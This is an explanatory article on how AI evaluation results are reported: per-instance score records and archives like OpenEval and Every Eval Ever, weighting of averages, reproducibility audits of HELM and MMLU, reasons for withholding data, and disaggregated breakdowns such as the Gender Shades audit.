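# Reporting AI evaluation results by instance, by task and by capability profile

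## What an evaluation measures and what an average leaves out

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of questions or problems and scoring each answer. Developers use the results to compare a new model with older ones, companies use them to choose between products, and governments use them to judge risk. They usually see one number per test, such as the percentage of correct answers, which summarizes hundreds or thousands of separate results. Researchers have proposed several ways to report more detail, from releasing every scored answer to describing the system's level on each of several abilities.

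### From one scored answer to the score matrix

An instance is a single question or problem in a test. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, call it an item. A benchmark is a standard collection of instances that evaluators run on many systems. Larger benchmarks group their instances into tasks, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension.

To score one instance, the evaluator puts it into a prompt, runs the system with chosen settings, extracts the answer from the output and compares it with a key. A right answer usually earns 1 and a wrong one 0, though a score can also be a time, a quality grade or the reward a game-playing agent collected. The same model may answer differently on a second try. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links governments' AI testing efforts, therefore recommends several trials per instance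 in its *Best Practice* (2026) guidance. The evaluator must then decide whether to record the mean of the trials or give a 1 if any trial succeeds, and this choice changes what the test measures.

Small technical choices at this stage can affect a score more than anything else does. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks and found one whose software cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 produced a line break while reasoning, before giving an answer, so the software recorded empty outputs. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 percentage points. Readers who see only a published average cannot tell empty outputs from wrong answers.

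Once every system has faced every instance, the scores fill a table with a row for each system, a column for each instance and a score in each cell. This is the score matrix. Here is an invented one, with six easy instances (E) and four hard ones (H):

| System | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 | E5 | E6 | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 70% |
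| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |

Both systems get seven of the ten right, so both score 70%. But A gets all the easy ones and a quarter of the hard ones, while B gets half the easy ones and all the hard ones.

### Two averages and their weights

There are two common ways to turn a row of the matrix into one number. Write *s*<sub>t,k</sub> for a system's score on instance *k* of task *t*, *K*<sub>t</sub> for the number of instances in that task, *T* for the number of tasks and *K* for the number of instances in the whole benchmark. The mean over instances pools everything:

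$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K_t}s_{t,k}$$

The mean over tasks, which Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, describe as the usual procedure for benchmarks with many tasks, averages within each task and then across tasks:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{1}{K_t}\sum_{k=1}^{K_t}s_{t,k}\right)$$

A mean over all *K* instances gives each instance weight 1/*K*, so a task counts in proportion to the number of instances it contains. A mean over *T* tasks gives each task weight 1/*T*, so an instance counts for more in a task with few instances than in a task with many.

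MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, has 100 test questions on abstract algebra and 390 on high-school macroeconomics, according to *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024). A mean over instances therefore gives macroeconomics 3.9 times the weight of algebra. A mean over subjects weights the two equally, so each algebra question counts 3.9 times as much as a macroeconomics question. These ratios follow from how many questions the builders happened to collect, not from a judgment about what matters, which is why *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) rejects raw totals on MMLU as a fair summary. Weighting subjects equally does not solve the problem either. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) found that ranking models by average accuracy represented both of these subjects poorly.

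In practice the gap between the two means is often small. On *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scores 37.2% averaged over instances, 35.1% averaged over seven categories and 36.5% averaged over 21 finer abilities. A drawback of weighting abilities equally is that each instance in a small ability has more influence on the mean. One more solved instance raises the score of a ten-instance ability by 10 points, compared with about 0.21 points for the ability with 484 instances.

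Whether system A or B scores higher depends on how easy and hard work are weighted. If they count as two equal tasks, the systems no longer tie, because the mean over tasks is 62.5% for A and 75% for B. More generally, if a share *e* of the work is easy and both systems keep their success rates on each kind of work, A's expected score is 25 + 75*e* percent and B's is 100 − 50*e* percent. These are equal only when *e* = 0.6, which is the share of easy instances in the test. A firm whose work is 90% easy should expect 92.5% from A and 55% from B.

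When an average combines tests scored on different scales, the task with the biggest numbers dominates. In a toy example from Colombo and colleagues, three systems score between 10 and 15 on one task and below 6 on the other five. Their totals rank them in the same order as that one task, although three of the other tasks give the reverse order. The boundaries between benchmarks are also arbitrary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which fits a common scale to many benchmarks' average scores, acknowledges that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight. It used averages because instance-level results were unavailable for many benchmarks.

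### The case against reporting only the average

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), a policy article in *Science*, is the best-known version of this argument. It mainly argues that an average tells a reader little about where a system fails. For example, a face classifier with 90% accuracy had a far higher error rate on darker-skinned women. The article also cites a breast cancer screening system that did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital deciding whether to replace a radiologist with the system or use both would want to know about those missed cancers, which the overall figures don't show.

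An average depends on which instances the evaluator chose as well as on the system. Adding six easy instances would put A well ahead of B without any change in either system. Averages can mislead even more when systems are tested on different instances. If an evaluator tests A only on the hard instances and B only on the easy ones, B leads by 50% to 25%. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) studied this case in simulations, where rankings from simple averages grew steadily less accurate as the share of missing results and the gap in difficulty increased.

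An average also depends on how much weight each task receives. The leaderboard for BIG-bench, a benchmark with over 200 language tasks, averages across all of them, so a task on understanding sports affects the overall score as much as one on causal reasoning. Equal weighting may be defensible, but Burnell and colleagues observe that researchers seldom consider such decisions carefully or explain them.

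A reader who distrusts an average could in principle check the score matrix, but the article's last complaint is that researchers rarely release it. It cites a finding that only 4% of papers in top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. That finding was already dated by 2023 and doesn't describe current practice. It comes from *State of the Art* (Gundersen and Kjensmo, 2018), which surveyed 400 papers from two leading conference series between 2013 and 2016 and analysed the 325 empirical ones. One of its yes-or-no questions was whether a paper shared its results, meaning the actual outputs of the experiment. The complaint is still current, however. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), written by a team that has built a shared archive of such data, finds that evaluators still routinely discard the evidence on individual instances once they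 have computed the average.

The *Science* article ends in four guidelines:

1. Break performance down by the features of a problem that theory or evidence links to success, and explain any decision to aggregate.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically, and annotate each instance with its features.
3. Release every recorded result for each system on each instance, including response times and traces of the system's actions where they exist.
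4. Release the information about each test instance too, with its labels and annotated features.

Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that a detailed breakdown takes labour, since people have to decide which features matter and annotate the instances. Small groups of instances can also differ by chance. They recommend using large and varied sets of instances, correcting for multiple comparisons, and listing the important features before looking at the results. They weigh these drawbacks against the harm a failure could do, so a detailed breakdown is easier to justify for a medical system than for a game-playing one.

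Later work has measured how much scores on individual instances can change while the average stays nearly the same. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the change in a model's score on instance *i* between two conditions. The change in the average is the mean of the *d*<sub>i</sub>, in which gains and losses cancel, while the mean of the absolute values |*d*<sub>i</sub>| counts both. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) computed both for an experiment that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the average was 0.68 percentage points, while the median of the mean absolute change was 6.78 points. Someone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the extra text hardly mattered. The pairings share questions and related models, however, so these results describe one dataset and may not be typical.

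Equal averages can also come from different kinds of failure. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work by the US standards agency, compares two tasks on which a group of language models averaged roughly 83%. One task has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent when a table question was repeated than when a logic question was, but their results varied more from one table question to the next. A user can learn to avoid a particular kind of table question, but it is harder to plan around a model that gets the same logic question right one time and wrong the next.

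### What an average is good for

Burnell and colleagues themselves call the standard practice of reporting averages understandable, since averages allow quick and simple comparison. Nobody can compare two rows of ten thousand cells by eye. A single number also gives a development team a definite target and shows whether a recent change helped.

An average is also less noisy than its parts. Its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation, is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of instances. For a system that is right 70% of the time, the standard error is about 14 points on ten instances and 1.4 points on a thousand. The scores of A and B would therefore be very weak evidence about real systems, and their scores on the four hard instances would be weaker still. Splitting a benchmark into groups loses some of the precision of the overall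 average.

The standard error depends on which kind of accuracy the evaluator wants to estimate. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, or performance on the fixed questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance across the larger population of similar questions. The formula above suits generalized accuracy and overstates the uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. Evaluators publish many scores without saying which kind they mean.

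Changing the weights does not always change the rankings much. *GENEB* (2026), a benchmark of 100 tasks for models of genetic sequences, ranked 40 models once with equal weight for every task and once with equal weight for every category of task. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.988, where 1 means the same order. The study also found that rankings within categories were unstable. A biologist can use either average to choose a good all-round model, but not to choose a model for a single category.

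Official guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science now takes roughly this position. It accepts summary statistics for headline comparisons but considers them insufficient on their own, and suggests mean accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk. That seems right. An average works well when the test resembles the intended use and mistakes are about equally serious, but where safety is concerned, some mistakes are usually more serious than others.

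### Performance and capability

Most people who read a score want to learn about the system rather than the test. A score measures performance, which is how well a system does on a given set of instances, and it changes when the set changes. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as an underlying property of the system that explains and predicts its success across tasks. Success should increase with the capability and decrease as instances become more demanding.

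*Not a Number*, a 2022 paper by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, describes a thought experiment in which an agent has to find its way through an environment to a reward. It succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. The evaluator then adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes all of those, its success rate rises to about 95%, though its ability to navigate hasn't changed. The paper also describes a real case from a competition in which software agents attempted tasks inspired by animal cognition. Two agents had similar success rates, but one did well whenever the reward was large and close, while the other's failures followed no clear pattern. The paper suggests that the agent with predictable limits may be the better one to deploy.

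Inferring capability from performance can also go wrong in the other direction. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that a failed test does not prove that the ability is absent. The model whose output stopped at the first line break is an example. The inference therefore always requires an assumption about what else affects the score. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluators should state their theory of capability openly, uses question wording as its test case. A benchmark instance is one of many possible phrasings of a question. Without an assumption about how phrasing affects success, evaluators cannot tell from the data whether the model is weak or the question is awkwardly worded.

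System A succeeds on easy instances and mostly fails on hard ones, as a single level of ability would predict, but System B does not follow this pattern. The difficulty labels may reflect what is hard for people, which may differ from what is hard for B. This is plausible because NIST found, on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, only a weak relation between the difficulty that question writers had assigned and the difficulty for 22 language models. Alternatively, something unrelated to the ability, such as an unusual answer format, may cause B to fail on the easy instances. The 70% score is compatible with either explanation, so an evaluator would have to look at the answers to tell them apart.

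Fuller reporting takes three main forms. Reporting by instance means releasing the cells of the score matrix, with the inputs, outputs and test conditions behind them. Disaggregated reporting gives a score for each slice, a group of instances that share a feature such as topic, language or difficulty. In this example, A would score 100% and 25% on the two slices, and B would score 50% and 100%. A capability profile estimates the system's level on each of several capabilities, based on what each instance demands and which instances the system got right. Disaggregated scores and profiles both require a saved score matrix. Disaggregated scores also require labels on the instances, and profiles require ratings of what the instances demand.

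## Recording and publishing the result on every instance

Each cell of the score matrix holds one number. To check it, a reader needs to know what the evaluator asked, how the system ran and what it answered. Evaluation software produces all of this during a test, so an evaluator who wants to publish results by instance mainly has to decide what to keep, what format to use and who may see it.

### What a usable record holds

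Every Eval Ever, a shared archive of evaluation results, shows an example record on its Hugging Face page. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters is asked, "If 2^10 = 4^x, what is the value of x?" The record contains the question, the reference answer, the model's full reply, the "5" that the software extracted from that reply, and a score of 1. It also identifies the model, the instance and the test run. The run's identifier links to another file, which can include the run's settings.

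A full record has more fields than this, and each one guards against a particular mistake:

| Field | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reference answer | The instance as the benchmark's builders wrote it | Nobody can match results from two sources or notice a wrong key |
| Prompt as given | The exact text the system received, with any instructions and worked examples | A difference in wording passes for a difference between systems |
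| System and settings | Model version, provider or local software, randomness ("temperature"), limit on output length | Nobody can repeat the test |
| Output | The full reply, or the probabilities of the answer options if the software compares those | An empty reply looks like a wrong one |
| Extraction | The part of the reply that the software took as the answer, and the rule it used | A formatting slip looks like ignorance |
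| Score | The value, the metric, and whether higher is better | Readers may take a bad score for a good one |
| Trace, for agents | Every message, tool call and tool result | Readers cannot see at which step the agent failed |

The question and the prompt need separate fields because evaluation software rewrites questions before sending them to the model. It may add an instruction, letter the options or put solved examples in front. Repeating the test requires the exact prompt, while having the original question makes it easier to find the same question in another evaluator's data.

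Test software can also get the score wrong, and stored records may be the only way to find out. Gilda and Gilda's *Position* (2026) describes a case that arose while developers were building a test system for AI agents. Two parts of the software, written in different programming languages, used different defaults for the same setting, and the system recorded every failed script as a success. The usual software tests and inspection of the outputs both missed the bug, and the developers found it only by searching the database.

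Agents need the longest records because they work in several steps, such as running commands and editing files, and an agent's final answer gives little indication of why it failed. The record also has to include more settings, such as the tools the agent had, its limit on messages or tokens, and the isolated environment it worked in. The scaffold, the software that connects a language model to its tools, can matter as much as the model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives results from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% with the scaffold Claude Code and 42.2% with another, CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 did better with CORE-Agent, scoring 51.1% compared with 42.2% with Claude Code.

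### LLaMA 65B at 63.7 and 48.8

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by the company Hugging Face, noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper. To find out why, Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs that run MMLU. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7% with Stanford's HELM, 63.6% with MMLU's original code, and 48.8% with the LM Evaluation Harness, which the leaderboard used.

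The questions and the answer key were the same each time. The prompts differed slightly: HELM and the original code began with a line naming the subject, while the Harness left this out and put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs also had different ways of deciding what the model had answered. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and each program used these probabilities differently:

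- The original code compared the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest. The model could earn the point even if it would rather have written something else entirely.
- HELM let the model write its most probable continuation. Anything other than the correct letter was wrong.
- The Harness compared the probabilities of four complete answers, each consisting of the letter and the text after it. It added up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which can favour short answers unless the evaluator corrects for length.

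HELM and the original code agree, but both include the subject line and both use single letters. The totals therefore can't show how much of the 15-point gap came from the prompt and how much from the scoring rule.

No fixed correction would convert one score into the other, because the gap changes direction between models. GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, scored 25.6% with HELM and 33.3% with the Harness. The ranking changes too. Falcon-40B scored 57.1% with HELM, which put it behind LLaMA 65B, and 52.7% with the Harness, which put it ahead.

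Instance records from HELM and the Harness would have let a reader compare the two prompts for one question and see how each program arrived at its answer. They would not have made the scores interchangeable. The Harness score depends on the probabilities of the four full answers, which can't be recovered from the letter saved by HELM, so anyone who wanted that score would still have to run the model again. An MMLU score from the Harness also needs a version number, because volunteers later changed the Harness to match the original code.

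Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which maintains HELM, later ran all of MMLU on the major models itself. Its *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) used the same five solved examples per subject for every model, and the same prompts for every model except Claude. It compared the resulting scores with those the developers had reported. CRFM also released all the raw prompts and predictions, so an outsider investigating a discrepancy can at least examine HELM's results question by question.

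### OpenEval and Every Eval Ever

HELM and other evaluation programs each use their own file format, so anyone who wants to combine their results first has to convert the files. Two archives from 2026 try to do this conversion once for everybody, but they organise the results differently.

OpenEval, the archive that accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, has one entry per instance. The top level of an entry holds the question, the reference answers, and the name and version of the benchmark. The next level holds the responses, each from exactly one model, with the prompt as adapted for that model, the configuration and any tools. Each response has one or more scores. Because a response's identifier begins with that of its instance, contributors can add a new model's answers to an existing question without restructuring anything. The format places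 few restrictions on the form of questions and responses, so it can hold dialogues and agents as well as multiple choice.

The archive has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 instances. If every model had answered every instance, there would be about 71 million responses, so at most about 15% of the score matrix is filled. Each dataset has results from between 11 and 252 models. Comparisons within one dataset are safer than comparisons across the whole archive, which would have the problem of missing results that *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* simulated. OpenEval's builders have already used the archive to look for faulty questions and to study what some benchmarks measure.

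Every Eval Ever has one aggregate record per test run, which covers who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, and the scores. It can point to an optional companion file with a line for every instance. For each score, the record states the metric and whether higher is better, since 0.31 might be a respectable share of coding problems solved or an undesirable rate of toxic output. Batzner and colleagues made few fields compulsory so that the archive could include existing results with incomplete documentation.

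The archive keeps conflicting results. Both LLaMA 65B scores are valid records under its rules, each with the name of the software that produced it, and the maintainers don't decide between them. Nobody can edit a record once it is in the archive. A correction is a new record, and the old one stays with a note attached so that earlier analyses can be repeated.

Converters turn the logs of three common evaluation programs into this format, but only the one for HELM always writes an instance file. The converter for Inspect, a program from the UK's AI Security Institute, writes one if the log contains individual samples. The converter for the LM Evaluation Harness writes one only if the evaluator saved the samples and turned on the option to write the file. If an instance has no numeric score, this last converter gives it a score of 0 and marks the answer as incorrect, so users can tell a missing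 result from a wrong answer only by checking the record's other fields.

A third collection, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*, is larger than OpenEval. As of October 2026, it listed 270 benchmarks with 8.4 million instances and 92.1 million responses. These totals are a poor guide to how many systems a researcher can compare, because many of the datasets cover only one. NaturalReasoning, for example, contributes over 1.1 million instances, but they come with answers from a single model and no grades.

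### How much of Every Eval Ever reaches the instance level

In May 2026 Every Eval Ever covered 22,235 models, 2,273 benchmarks and 31 reporting formats. A guide to the project, EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*, reports about 229,000 results. These are mostly averages over a whole benchmark or a part of it, so they aren't comparable with OpenEval's 10.7 million individual responses. The number of models is too high because the archive counts different spellings of the same name separately. Its list of most-tested models has entries for both "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and it also has an entry for humans.

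Batzner and colleagues do not report how many records have an instance file, but this could be counted from the archive's index, which lists whether each record has one. The sources of the records allow a rough estimate. About 71% come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and papers seldom include individual answers. Another 12% come from Hugging Face, nearly all of them apparently from the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard, which the archive imported as scores. If neither group has instance files, at most 17% of the records can have them. The share is probably well below that, since much of the remainder comes from other leaderboards. HELM's group, whose logs always convert to instance files, supplied about 2%.

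Some of the instance data in the archive is good enough to analyze. Batzner and colleagues fitted a statistical model of difficulty and ability to three datasets: 198 graduate-level science questions with answers from 69 systems, 350 instances from a test of AI judges with 55 systems, and 63 word puzzles with 46 systems. But for most benchmarks in the archive, a researcher who wants instance-level results will probably have to look elsewhere or run the models again. The team estimates that repeating all the runs would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, with a middle estimate of about $220,000. This assumes 1,000 short questions per benchmark, so evaluating agents would cost far more.

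Many of the aggregate records also lack basic settings. When each of the 31 formats has equal weight, only 23% of records give the temperature and only 23% give the maximum output length. With the same weighting, 27% name the platform that ran the model, but this falls to under 2% when every row has equal weight, because the largest sources almost never report it. The same choice between two means arises with benchmark scores.

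*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result after cleaning up the names of models and benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a minimal rerun. For agent benchmarks, the agent's plan and step limits were always missing. This is hardly independent confirmation, since the data come from Every Eval Ever. Some of the gaps may also have arisen during collection. If a contributor copies a score from a leaderboard, the record will lack the temperature even if the evaluator published it elsewhere.

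### Comparing official results with reruns

Batzner and colleagues used the instance format to check whether published HELM results could be reproduced. They ran three small open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) on 14 HELM benchmarks, converted the official and the new results to the same format, and compared scores instance by instance. They computed a hash, a short code derived from the exact text, for each prompt and its correct answer, and treated two records as the same instance only if the codes matched.

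This precaution mattered for a benchmark called Entity-Matching, which asks whether two shop listings describe the same product. The official and new runs each had 1,000 instances, numbered in the same way, but none of the hashes matched. HELM draws its sample at random from a table, using a fixed starting number so that everybody gets the same sample. A newer version of a data-processing library had changed the order of the rows, so the same starting number selected different products. Matching instances by number would have measured agreement between answers to different questions. The comparisons for all three models on this benchmark were therefore unusable, which left 39 usable comparisons out of 42.

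The largest disagreement among these 39 came from Pythia on a test of reasoning in plain language. The official records contained empty replies with scores of zero, while the rerun produced text and got low but positive scores. Batzner and colleagues could see the empty replies in the instance file, but they had to go back to HELM's own logs and source code to find the cause. HELM's recipe cut replies off at the first line break, and every reply from the service that apparently ran the official test began with a line break. Berriche and colleagues found the same kind of fault in a cybersecurity benchmark.

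On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores agreed for each of the three models. Here the recipe tells the model to sample its answers at random, so some disagreement is normal. Let *p*<sub>i</sub> be the probability that one run scores 1 on instance *i*. Two independent runs agree if both succeed or both fail, which has probability *p*<sub>i</sub>² + (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>)². Averaged over instances, with p̄ as the mean of the *p*<sub>i</sub>, the expected agreement is

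$$\bar{p}^2+(1-\bar{p})^2+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

If every instance had a 4% chance of success, the two runs would agree about 92% of the time. If every instance had a 50% chance, they would agree half the time. Agreement rises when instances vary in difficulty, because two runs tend to agree on very easy and very hard questions. Batzner and colleagues conclude that the observed figures are consistent with random sampling. They are, but the formula can give any value from 50% to 100%, so 92% is only weak evidence for that explanation. Two reruns on the same machine would show how much disagreement sampling causes on its own. The official file also kept one answer per question while the rerun kept five, so the two were not fully comparable.

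The remaining disagreements were real changes of answer, mostly from Pythia. The team suspects that the software used to run the models caused them, but could not separate its effect from other causes, such as numerical precision. All three models are small and old by current standards, so these percentages are weak evidence of how reproducible recent results are. The audit is better evidence that the method is useful, because it found a changed sample and a set of empty replies.

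### Reasons for withholding results

The most common objection to publishing instances is contamination. If test questions and their answers are public, they may end up in training data, and a model's score on a test it has trained on no longer shows how it would handle new problems. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that secrecy also has drawbacks, because developers need to know the test questions to filter them out of their training data, and outsiders need to see the model's answers to investigate a suspected leak.

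This reply works best for developers who want to avoid contamination. ISED, Canada's industry ministry, is more pessimistic in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post for the international network of government testing bodies. Evaluators sometimes put a "canary string", a unique marker, into test files so that developers can find and remove them. ISED says it is still hard to keep anything public out of training sets, and that a developer could also use a published test to generate similar questions for training. It concludes that evaluators can reduce the risk substantially only by withholding a large proportion of the test. ISED seems right about new benchmarks, but publishing each model's results adds much less risk when the questions and answers have been public for years, as with MMLU.

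Evaluators can also choose something between full release and secrecy. In a held-out design, they publish part of the benchmark and keep the rest for later tests. Under an embargo, they release everything after a fixed period, such as one evaluation cycle. With verified access, researchers register, agree to terms of use and sometimes prove who they are before they see the data. If even that is too risky, evaluators can describe how they built and validated the test and add some invented examples. Each option leaves outsiders able to check something different:

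| Arrangement | What outsiders can check | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out set | The scoring of every public instance, and any gap between public and hidden scores | The scoring of the hidden instances |
| Embargo | Everything, once the embargo ends | The result until then, which may be when people act on it |
| Verified access | Everything, for approved researchers | The approved researchers' conclusions, for everyone else |
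| Description only | Whether the design suits the claim | Every score |

A held-out set also gives evidence of contamination, because a model that has trained on the public part should do better on that part. The two parts need to be large and equally hard. Suppose a benchmark has 800 public and 200 hidden instances, and a model without contamination would get about 80% of both right. The difference between its two scores then has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could well be due to chance. Hiding more instances makes the comparison more precise, up to an even split, but leaves fewer for outsiders to examine. ISED suggests that independent bodies should keep the hidden part and run the tests on it, which would at least prevent developers from grading their own models. It leaves open how much to withhold.

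An evaluator who can't publish the questions could still publish the scores, with a code number for each instance. Outsiders could then recompute the average, see which systems fail on the same instances and find questions that strong systems get wrong more often than weak ones. But they couldn't tell whether those questions were faulty without reading them.

Licences and privacy are harder to work around. A benchmark's builder may have no right to redistribute its texts, and real medical or educational questions may contain personal details. The OpenEval team therefore asks for release only where it is legal and ethical, and acknowledges that registering researchers doesn't remove a licence restriction. The end of an embargo doesn't remove one either. Anonymisation sometimes helps. For example, the Stanford AIMS Lab collection includes models' transcriptions of 513 anonymised homework samples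 on electrical circuits.

Some results are dangerous to publish in full. A test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon may contain correct instructions, and so may the model's answers. ISED recommends giving different readers different levels of detail. The public would get a description of the dataset and enough information to judge the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, could receive the sensitive material under controls, and the developer might need all of it to fix the problem. The same applies to methods for getting round a model's safeguards, since a full record of successful attacks would show others how to repeat them. The Stanford collection, however, includes over 200,000 instances from a public challenge in which people tried to manipulate AI email assistants with malicious messages.

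The objection about labour has a fairly good answer, because the evaluator has already produced the responses and only has to convert, check and upload them. This can still take a lot of work if the format isn't settled. Gilda and Gilda revised their output formats 13 times in five weeks, each time because an analysis needed a field they had not recorded. A shared format spares each team most of this work. Running a shared archive takes continuing work and money, because somebody has to recruit contributors, correct errors and pay for storage for years. The OpenEval team says this needs sustained funding.

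Storing the results of a single evaluation is cheap by comparison. At roughly four characters per token, a question of 100 tokens and an answer of 20 take up about half a kilobyte, so 1,000 instances need half a megabyte. If an agent uses 100,000 tokens per instance, 1,000 instances need about 400 megabytes, before any screenshots or files. That is still manageable for the organisation that ran the agent, but the total becomes large for an archive that collects such traces from everyone.

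### Official guidance and what developers publish

ISED's post says that evaluators should be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should state:

- the purpose of the evaluation and the uses it is meant to inform;
- what they measured and how;
- the exact system and its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the result;
- any conflict of interest.

If another AI model graded the answers, ISED also calls for reporting that model's version and the prompt it received. It calls for a confidence interval in nearly every evaluation. In its example, a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right has a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which overlaps with the interval for a model that gets 87 right.

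All of this would make a published score easier to interpret, and much of it is missing from the records in Every Eval Ever. But an evaluator could meet ISED's minimum with a well-documented average, whereas Burnell and colleagues, in their third guideline, ask for every recorded result on every instance. ISED describes its proposals as consistent with NIST's AI 800-2 guidance and with the network's own *Best Practice*. It also points evaluators to a reporting template from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and expects such templates to become more common. Batzner and colleagues read the European Union's AI Act as requiring reproducible risk assessments, which current reporting would not support.

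Developers' own reports appear to contain even less detail than those of outside evaluators. Reuel and colleagues found 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark for which both the developer and an outside party had reported results. On average, the outside parties' records included 16.6% of the basic settings, such as temperature and output length, while the developers' included 0.0%. The comparison covers records in a public archive, so it may miss settings that a developer published in a long technical report. Even so, collection errors alone seem unlikely to explain a zero across 180 pairs, and these settings are far less revealing than a full set of answers would be.

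Developers may have commercial reasons to withhold settings and answers. Settings can be proprietary, a full set of answers exposes every embarrassing failure, and competitors could train their own models on good answers. The two archives cannot compel anyone to contribute. Their builders hope people will do so in return for access to pooled data and credit for their work. Reuel and colleagues show readers which fields are missing but do not grade developers.

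Outside evaluators can fill part of the gap by running public models themselves, as Stanford did with MMLU. Hugging Face now lets anyone propose a score for a model's page, with a link to the full record in Every Eval Ever. The EvalEval Coalition has built a converter for this that handles four benchmarks so far. The model's developer can hide the score on the model's page, but the record stays in the archive.

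It is still rare for more than one party to report a result for the same model and benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had done so for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark in their data. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, the results in 94 of 181 groups differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Some of those differences will be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error. If the organisations published their instance records, a reader could find the questions on which their results differ. An outsider can't produce a second set of records for a model that isn't yet public unless the developer grants access.

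## Breaking results down by group, task and feature

Once an evaluator has saved the score for every instance, anyone who also knows something about the instances can look for the places where a system fails. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose features that might affect success. For a written question these could be its topic, language or length. For a photograph they could be the lighting and the skin type of the person in it.
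2. Assign each instance to a slice, using existing labels, human annotators or a language model. Combining two features gives narrower slices, such as long questions in Swahili.
3. Compute a score for each slice, with an interval that shows how far chance could have moved it.
4. Compare the slices with one another, or compare two systems on the same slice.

Results are easiest to break down by a benchmark's own tasks, because the instances are already labelled that way, but these tasks can fail to isolate the skill a model lacks. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) gives the example of a model that can extract an answer from a single passage but can't combine evidence from several paragraphs. Calling this model weak at reading comprehension would be misleading, and the instances it fails may be spread across several benchmarks.

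### The Gender Shades audit

The best-known breakdown concerns software that labels a photographed face as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Existing collections of faces contained few darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4% of the 500 people in IJB-A, a US government benchmark, and 7.4% of those in Adience. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries cover a wide range of skin tones.

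Three annotators labelled each person's gender from name, title and appearance. A dermatologist settled the skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The audit counts types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a label read off a photograph could easily be one step out. The table gives the percentage of faces in each group that the services got wrong:

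| Service | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 0.3% |

Face++, the classifier with 90% accuracy in the *Science* article by Burnell and colleagues, misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. A breakdown by skin type alone would have shown that it got 16.5% of darker-skinned people wrong, but not that nearly all of these were women, or that it did as well with darker-skinned men as with lighter-skinned men. The dataset has about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 34.5% is uncertain by about 6 points either way, but chance can't explain the gap.

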